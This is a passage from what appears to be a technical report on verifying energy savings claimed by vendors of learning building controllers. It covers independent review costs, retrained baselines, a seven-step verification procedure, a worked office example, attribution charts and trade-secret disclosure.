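Supporters of a compulsory rule can point out that the federal government is one of the most capable customers a contractor can have. It has its own guidelines, engineers, auditors and energy data, yet it still paid for savings that its own records contradicted. A school or a mid-sized landlord is unlikely to do better with a machine-learning baseline that nobody on its staff understands.

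The argument for independent verification is stronger for tradable certificates and for incentives funded through electricity bills, because the people who pay for inflated savings are not parties to the contract.

The main objection is cost. EVO's draft suggests that a year's M&V should typically cost less than 10% of the year's savings. In its example, a project is expected to save $100,000 a year, and $5,000 of M&V estimates the savings to within $25,000 at 90% confidence. It may be reasonable to spend up to $10,000, but not $20,000, to narrow that margin to $7,000.

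Smaller projects can afford little outside verification. A controller that saves 5% of a $200,000 energy bill saves $10,000 a year, and EVO's guideline would allow at most $1,000 of that for all M&V, perhaps enough for a day of a specialist's time. A legally required $5,000 outside review would take half the savings, and many owners would reasonably decide not to install the controller.

Few people also have the skills to verify a learned baseline. If every project needed an outside verifier next year, many would get someone who had never examined one and who worked from a checklist. That could be worse than no review, because people are less likely to check the savings themselves once a verifier has signed off. Verifiers would also compete for business, and if vendors chose and paid them, the lenient ones would probably get the most work.

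Some customers can protect themselves without a rule. A property company with 200 buildings can employ its own analyst, hold back part of the fee until it has checked the results, and stop buying from vendors whose claimed savings don't show up in its energy bills.

Reviewing only a random sample of projects would address much of the objection about cost. Suppose a certificate scheme has 100 projects that each save $10,000 a year, and an outside review costs $5,000 per project. Reviewing every project would cost $500,000, half of one year's savings. Reviewing ten would cost $50,000, or 5%. The scheme's administrator could appoint and pay the reviewers, as in Ontario's programme evaluations, so that vendors would not choose their own.

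Reviews will deter deliberate exaggeration only if the penalty makes up for the low chance of being reviewed. A vendor that overclaims by $4,000 has a nine-in-ten chance of keeping the money, an expected gain of $3,600. Because the chance of review is one in ten, the penalty on top of repayment must exceed $36,000. Penalties won't prevent honest mistakes, but the ten reviews would give the administrator a rough estimate of their average size.

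EVO's *Generally Accepted M&V Principles* (2018) tie M&V spending to the financial consequences of overstating or understating savings. On that basis, it makes sense to require outside review for large contracts, while schemes that spend other people's money could review a random sample of their smaller projects.

Technical independence, by contrast, costs little. The owner can usually get meter readings directly from the utility, and the vendor can hand over a frozen copy of the baseline when the parties sign the plan. Neither step requires a third party, and both make a later review possible if the owner wants one. There seems to be no good reason to leave them out of a contract, even for a small project.

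### Models that change after the review

None of these rules explicitly covers a baseline that the vendor retrains after a verifier approves it, but two of them give a customer grounds to object.

Under IPMVP, the reviewer checks each savings report against the M&V plan, which must describe the model. A report based on a retrained model no longer matches the plan, so a careful reviewer should reject it or ask the parties to amend the plan. This works only if the reviewer can tell that the model has changed, which the engineer in the office tower couldn't.

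The federal rule is more specific about what justifies a new baseline. FindLaw's copy of the regulation allows adjustments for changes beyond the contractor's control, such as changes in the weather or in the building's size, hours of use or equipment. If tenants have installed new servers, the contractor can ask for an adjustment because of them, and the agency can check that they exist. Retraining the contractor's own model is within its control, so it doesn't justify an adjustment under this rule.

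Disclosure of retraining is less certain. The Federal Energy Management Program requires annual reports to give details of any adjustments, but a contractor may in good faith consider retraining routine software maintenance and not report it. A contract can remove the doubt by defining any change to the baseline's code, weights or training data as an adjustment that needs approval.

Approval has to be affordable. If a vendor retrains the baseline every quarter and an outside review of each new version costs $2,000, the reviews cost $8,000 a year. Under EVO's 10% guideline, the project would have to save at least $80,000 a year to justify them, even if the rest of its M&V were free. A vendor that retrains every night can't realistically have each version reviewed. It can still retrain the controller as often as it likes, as long as the baseline used for payment remains the one the verifier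 approved.

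## What a verifier must examine in a learned baseline

To hold a vendor to an approved baseline, a verifier needs enough material to rerun it. Published guidance on automated savings claims covers much of that material but mostly assumes an engineer fits the model once. For a learned baseline, the verifier also needs to know which version ran, which days of data it was trained on and whether the controller was on.

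### What existing guidance asks for

LBNL's 2019 list for savings claims based on whole-building meter data has nine parts, some optional. The most useful is a narrative about the model. In it, the claimant identifies the type of equation or algorithm, the data sources and the software version, and explains which loads each meter serves and how the analysis treats missing readings, outliers and on-site generation.

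The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) oversees programmes that pay for savings measured at the meter, an approach it calls normalized metered energy consumption (NMEC). *Site-Level NMEC Technical Guidance* (Granderson, Gruendling and colleagues, 2019) asks planners to explain why they included or left out each input, and how the inputs relate to the measures. For a learning controller, this is the best question on any of the lists, because planners must consider whether the controller can change each input.

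Granderson, Crowe and Fernandes (2020) give Connecticut a similar list in *Advanced Measurement and Verification (M&V) Implementation Resource Guide*. They want enough data, calculations and tools for a third party to review the result, and note that coefficients can support replication for many model types. For boosted trees or a neural network, the reviewer needs the model file.

CPUC's *Rulebook for Programs and Projects Based on Normalized Metered Energy Consumption* (2025) is binding on the programmes it covers. It requires that CPUC and its evaluators be able to replicate the savings calculations "to reach the same result".

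To limit extrapolation, one rule on these lists, which LBNL takes from Guideline 14, accepts only input values between 90% of the baseline minimum and 110% of the maximum. For temperatures, the accepted range depends on the scale. If baseline temperatures ranged from −10 to 30 °C, the rule accepts −9 to 33 °C, and so rejects some of the days used to train the model. In Fahrenheit, the same rule accepts the equivalent of −10.8 to 34.8 °C. A fixed margin in degrees would avoid the problem.

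The lists also include the software's version, which doesn't identify a learned baseline because one version of a program can fit a different model every night. None of the lists includes a daily record of the controller's status.

### A review in seven steps

The steps below combine this guidance with additional checks that learned baselines require. Checks marked "Inference" are based on how such baselines can fail, not on a published rule.

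| Step | Request | Run | Failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw data | Readings from the utility and the weather station | Compare them with the vendor's files | Missing meters or unexplained differences | LBNL for data sources; inference for going to the source |
| 2. Dates | All training dates, and the controller's status every day | Compare the status with the commands the building carried out | A controlled day in the training data | LBNL for installation dates; inference for the rest |
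| 3. Reproduction | The frozen model, its code and its inputs | Recalculate the savings | A different total | CPUC for replication; inference for the frozen file |
| 4. Held-back days | Days without the controller that played no part in training | Compare predictions with the meter | Errors above the plan's limit | Inference |
| 5. Weather regression | Nothing from the vendor | Fit a simple baseline to the same building | A large gap that nobody can explain | Inference |
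| 6. Versions | Every version, with its dates and the reason for it | Recalculate the savings under each | Payment based on a version outside the plan | Inference |
| 7. Adjustments | All adjustments and all dismissed events | Recalculate the savings with and without them | Missing evidence or one-sided treatment | CPUC for documentation; inference for dismissed events |

The verifier also has to visit the building. EVO's *IPMVP Generally Accepted M&V Principles* (2018) says an independent review should include field verification of the installation and look for independent evidence to support any savings forecast.

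### Data and dates

A verifier who works only from the vendor's files can't tell whether someone left out a meter or filled a gap in the data. For example, if a building starts using 40,000 kWh a year from its own rooftop solar panels, it buys 40,000 kWh less from the grid, which looks like a saving if the files include only the utility meter.

Separate meters for cooling energy also need a calibration record. CPUC accepts chilled-water flow meters that are accurate to within 2%. If the old meter read 1% high and its replacement reads 1% low, both meet that limit, but the change of meter creates a false saving of about 2%.

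Granderson, Crowe and Fernandes warn about missing and zero values in weather files. In the invented office with the baseline E = 300 − 10T, suppose software reads a missing temperature as 0 °C on a day when it was 12 °C. The baseline is then 300 kWh instead of 180 kWh, so the report overstates that day's savings by 120 kWh.

Installation dates are often imprecise. When they are, the Connecticut guide suggests leaving out one or two months on either side of the documented installation. CPUC requires a new baseline if more than 18 months pass between the end of the baseline period and the completion of the installation. A controller with a long tuning phase could reach that limit.

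The verifier should get the list of dates that the training program read, because a description such as "all conventional days" is too vague to check. Every day needs one label: training, model selection, held back, controlled, or excluded for a stated reason. The verifier then compares the controller's status flag with the commands that the building management system carried out. The flag isn't enough by itself, because it was wrong for most units in tests for *From Data to Valves*.

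### Rerunning and testing the model

When the parties sign the M&V plan, they can record the baseline file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so the verifier can confirm in seconds that a file is the agreed one. The hash should also cover the code that prepares the inputs, since a new rule for outliers can change the calculated savings even if the model stays the same.

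Some vendors already keep most of the records a verifier needs. *From Data to Valves* describes a system that saves the baseline together with the instructions for building its inputs, and stores each day's savings by date and model version. The system never reuses the version label of a released controller package.

The verifier should run the frozen model twice, first with the vendor's inputs and then with data from the utility and the weather station. If the first run gives a different total from the vendor's report, the problem lies in the file or the calculation. If only the second run gives a different total, the problem lies in the data. Rounding can differ slightly between computers, so the plan should set a tolerance in kilowatt-hours.

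A successful rerun proves that the vendor did the agreed calculation. A bad model can also pass that test, so the next one compares the model's predictions with measured energy use on days when the controller was off. If the model's hash was recorded before those days, the verifier knows without relying on the vendor's word that the model can't have trained on them.

The plan should set the limit on bias in proportion to the expected savings. A limit of 5%, like the one in *From Data to Valves*, allows an error half as large as a 10% saving. The verifier should also calculate the bias month by month, because seasonal errors can cancel over a year. *IPMVP's Snapshot on Advanced Measurement & Verification* (2020) recommends monthly error figures for this reason, but the average absolute percentage error it suggests doesn't show whether the baseline is too high or too low.

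Testing the model on held-back days can't show that an input the controller changes, such as fan run time, is safe to use, because the old controls ran the building on those days. The verifier has to check the input list for such inputs and rerun the model with the old controls' values.

### Other baselines, other versions and adjustments

A verifier can fit a weather regression without the vendor's help, using free tools such as Berkeley Lab's RMV2.0 and kW Engineering's NMECR. The regression may be less accurate than the vendor's model, as the tests on hundreds of buildings showed, so a gap between the two is a reason to investigate but doesn't show which one is wrong. Berkeley Lab similarly asks for an explanation when whole-building savings differ significantly from the sum of the estimates for each measure.

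The verifier should compare versions over the whole reporting period. Suppose version 1 gives savings of 80,000 kWh for the first half of a year and 60,000 kWh for the second, while version 2 gives 40,000 and 70,000 kWh. A report that uses version 1 through June and version 2 from July would show savings of 150,000 kWh, which is more than either version gives for the full year (140,000 and 110,000 kWh).

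CPUC requires the final report to document every adjustment and rejects the whole savings claim if a project hides the installation of other energy-saving measures. Granderson, Gruendling and colleagues want the plan to discuss how the team will avoid favouring adjustments in one direction. The verifier should therefore ask for the events the vendor dismissed and separately ask the site's staff what changed.

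EVO's wording supports checking for both overstated and understated savings. In its 2018 principles, EVO asked for estimates that don't overstate savings, and in *Principles of M&V* it now asks that they don't understate them either.

### One office, three savings figures

An invented office used 1,000,000 kWh in the year before a vendor installed a learning controller and 860,000 kWh in the year after. The frozen model in the M&V plan gives an adjusted baseline of 1,000,000 kWh, so the vendor reports savings of 140,000 kWh, or 14%. A version that the vendor retrained later gives 11%. The verifier's own regression, on temperature and day of the week, gives 8%. (All percentages are shares of the first year's use.)

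The average of the three figures is also 11%, but that is a coincidence and lends no support to the retrained version.

The vendor passes the early checks. Its data match the utility's and the weather station's, the frozen file has the right hash, and a rerun gives 140,000 kWh. Under the contract, the controller was switched off on 30 randomly chosen days, and the model's total for those days is 0.8% too high. If daily errors are typically 6% and nearly independent, a 30-day total would usually be off by about 1.1%.

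Three later findings explain the gaps:

- The vendor's model uses fan run time as an input, and the new controller runs the fans more slowly for longer. With the hours from the old schedule, the same model gives a baseline of 965,000 kWh.
- The regression's total for the 30 days is 2.1% too low. Door badges show that more people came to the office than in the year before, and adding badge counts raises the regression's baseline from 940,000 to 958,000 kWh.
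- The vendor retrained its model with 120 extra days whose status flag was "off". According to the command log, the controller was running on 90 of them.

| Baseline | Adjusted baseline (kWh) | Savings (kWh) | Savings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 1,000,000 | 140,000 | 14.0 |
| Frozen model, old fan hours | 965,000 | 105,000 | 10.5 |
| Retrained model | 970,000 | 110,000 | 11.0 |
| Retrained model, without the 90 controlled days | 995,000 | 135,000 | 13.5 |
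| The same, with old fan hours | 961,000 | 101,000 | 10.1 |
| Weather regression | 940,000 | 80,000 | 8.0 |
| Weather regression with badge counts | 958,000 | 98,000 | 9.8 |

The retrained model came close to the corrected figures because two errors partly cancelled. The controlled days lowered its baseline by 25,000 kWh and the fan hours raised it by 34,000 kWh. Without the daily status records, the verifier might have accepted 11% as a sensible compromise.

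The verifier should report that the model in the signed plan gives savings of 14%, and that this is about 35,000 kWh too high because the controller changed one of the model's inputs. The report should give a best estimate of about 10% and list the three corrected figures behind it. With a daily error of 6% and a correlation of 0.5 between successive days, Guideline 14's formula gives a margin of 1.1 percentage points at 90% confidence, which the verifier should treat as a minimum. The verifier should also explain why they rejected the retrained version.

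The contract determines whether the vendor can still charge for 14%. The verifier shouldn't settle that question by quietly substituting another number, since the parties agreed to the model.

If the frozen model had overpredicted energy use on the 30 days by 6% and the regression had been accurate, 8% would be the better figure. If the regression had underpredicted use on those days by 6% and the controller couldn't affect any of the vendor's inputs, 14% would be better supported. If there had been no days without the controller and no record of occupancy, the verifier might have been able to report only that savings were between 8% and 14%.

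### What attribution charts can and can't show

A feature-attribution chart might have led the verifier to the fan hours sooner. It shows how much each input raised or lowered a prediction compared with the average prediction. A common method, Shapley values, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the change in the prediction each one makes.

The earlier office has the baseline E = 200 + 10T + 30H, where H is the hours of fan run time. If baseline days averaged 20 °C and 10 hours, the average prediction is 700 kWh. On a day at 30 °C with 14 hours, the model predicts 920 kWh, and the chart splits the extra 220 kWh into 100 for temperature and 120 for run time. An engineer who sees the 120 kWh will want to know that the controller set the run time.

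Suppose the model's constant is 250 instead of 200. Every prediction, and therefore each day's reported savings, rises by 50 kWh. The chart still shows 100 for temperature and 120 for run time, because the average prediction has also risen by 50 kWh. A verifier therefore can't detect an error in the baseline's overall level from the chart's contributions, even though the full error is included in the savings.

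The chart also has no bar for an input that the model lacks, such as occupancy in the weather regression. An input with a short bar isn't necessarily harmless either. If fan hours and chilled-water flow rose and fell together in the baseline year, a tree model may rely mostly on flow. Fan hours would then look unimportant, even though the controller distorts the baseline through flow.

*From Data to Valves* reports Shapley values for the hotel baseline, with cooling degree-days accounting for 52.5% of the attribution and dew point for 29.1%. Every main effect had the sign that physics predicts, yet the baseline had failed its bias limit. The Shapley values were good evidence that the model responded sensibly to weather, but only a comparison with metered data could show that its predictions were too high or too low overall.

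### Trade secrets

Vendors may object that handing over a model gives away their product. In the Connecticut guide's table of M&V tools, Lucid was willing to disclose its method, while Gridium and Buildings Alive preferred to keep theirs proprietary. Only four of the 19 tools examined in *IPMVP's Snapshot on Advanced Measurement & Verification* were open source.

Under IPMVP's transparency principle, EVO wants documentation of the data, algorithms and software that "any involved party or independent reviewer can understand", and disclosure of possible conflicts of interest, but the principle doesn't require publication. The *Snapshot* goes further and defines full disclosure as enough detail for another practitioner to replicate the results if needed. It suggests that a non-disclosure agreement should be enough for a project sponsor who wants outside review of proprietary software.

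| Arrangement | How well it meets the principle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure to the reviewer | Fully, with usable files and documentation | The vendor has to trust the reviewer with its method |
| Supervised access on the vendor's computers | Mostly, if the reviewer can check the hash and enter independent data | The reviewer depends on the vendor for every later check |
| Deposit of the model with a third party | Only once a reviewer can open and run it | The files may be incomplete or may no longer run |
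| Independent baseline from meter and weather data | Fully for its own figure, not at all for the vendor's | It may be too imprecise for small savings |

Full disclosure under a non-disclosure agreement is the best of these options for a large contract. The reviewer can see the input list and training dates, refit the model and test changes to it, as the office's verifier had to do. Supervised access can work for a single review, but not if the vendor allows only a few prepared queries.

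A deposit preserves the agreed version of the model if the vendor goes out of business or the parties have a dispute in year six, but nobody can learn how the model works from a sealed file. The third party should run the deposited model once at the start and confirm that it reproduces a known result, since missing code is much easier to replace then. The contract must also specify who can open the deposit and when.

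An independent baseline avoids the secrecy problem if the parties agree to base payment on it. The vendor can then keep its learned baseline private. If payment still depends on the private model, a verifier can use the independent baseline to find a suspicious gap between the two, but not to determine how the vendor arrived at its figure.

The CPUC allows less secrecy. Its staff can ask for any algorithm or software used to calculate savings or payments, and a programme that uses a proprietary method needs extra approval before it starts.

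The vendor's valuable secret is usually the controller, which a verifier of savings rarely needs to see in full. The baseline may need little secrecy. In *From Data to Valves*, the linear model that the developers deployed beat the best tree ensemble by about 23% on their own combined score. A vendor with such a baseline could include it in the M&V plan and keep its controller private.
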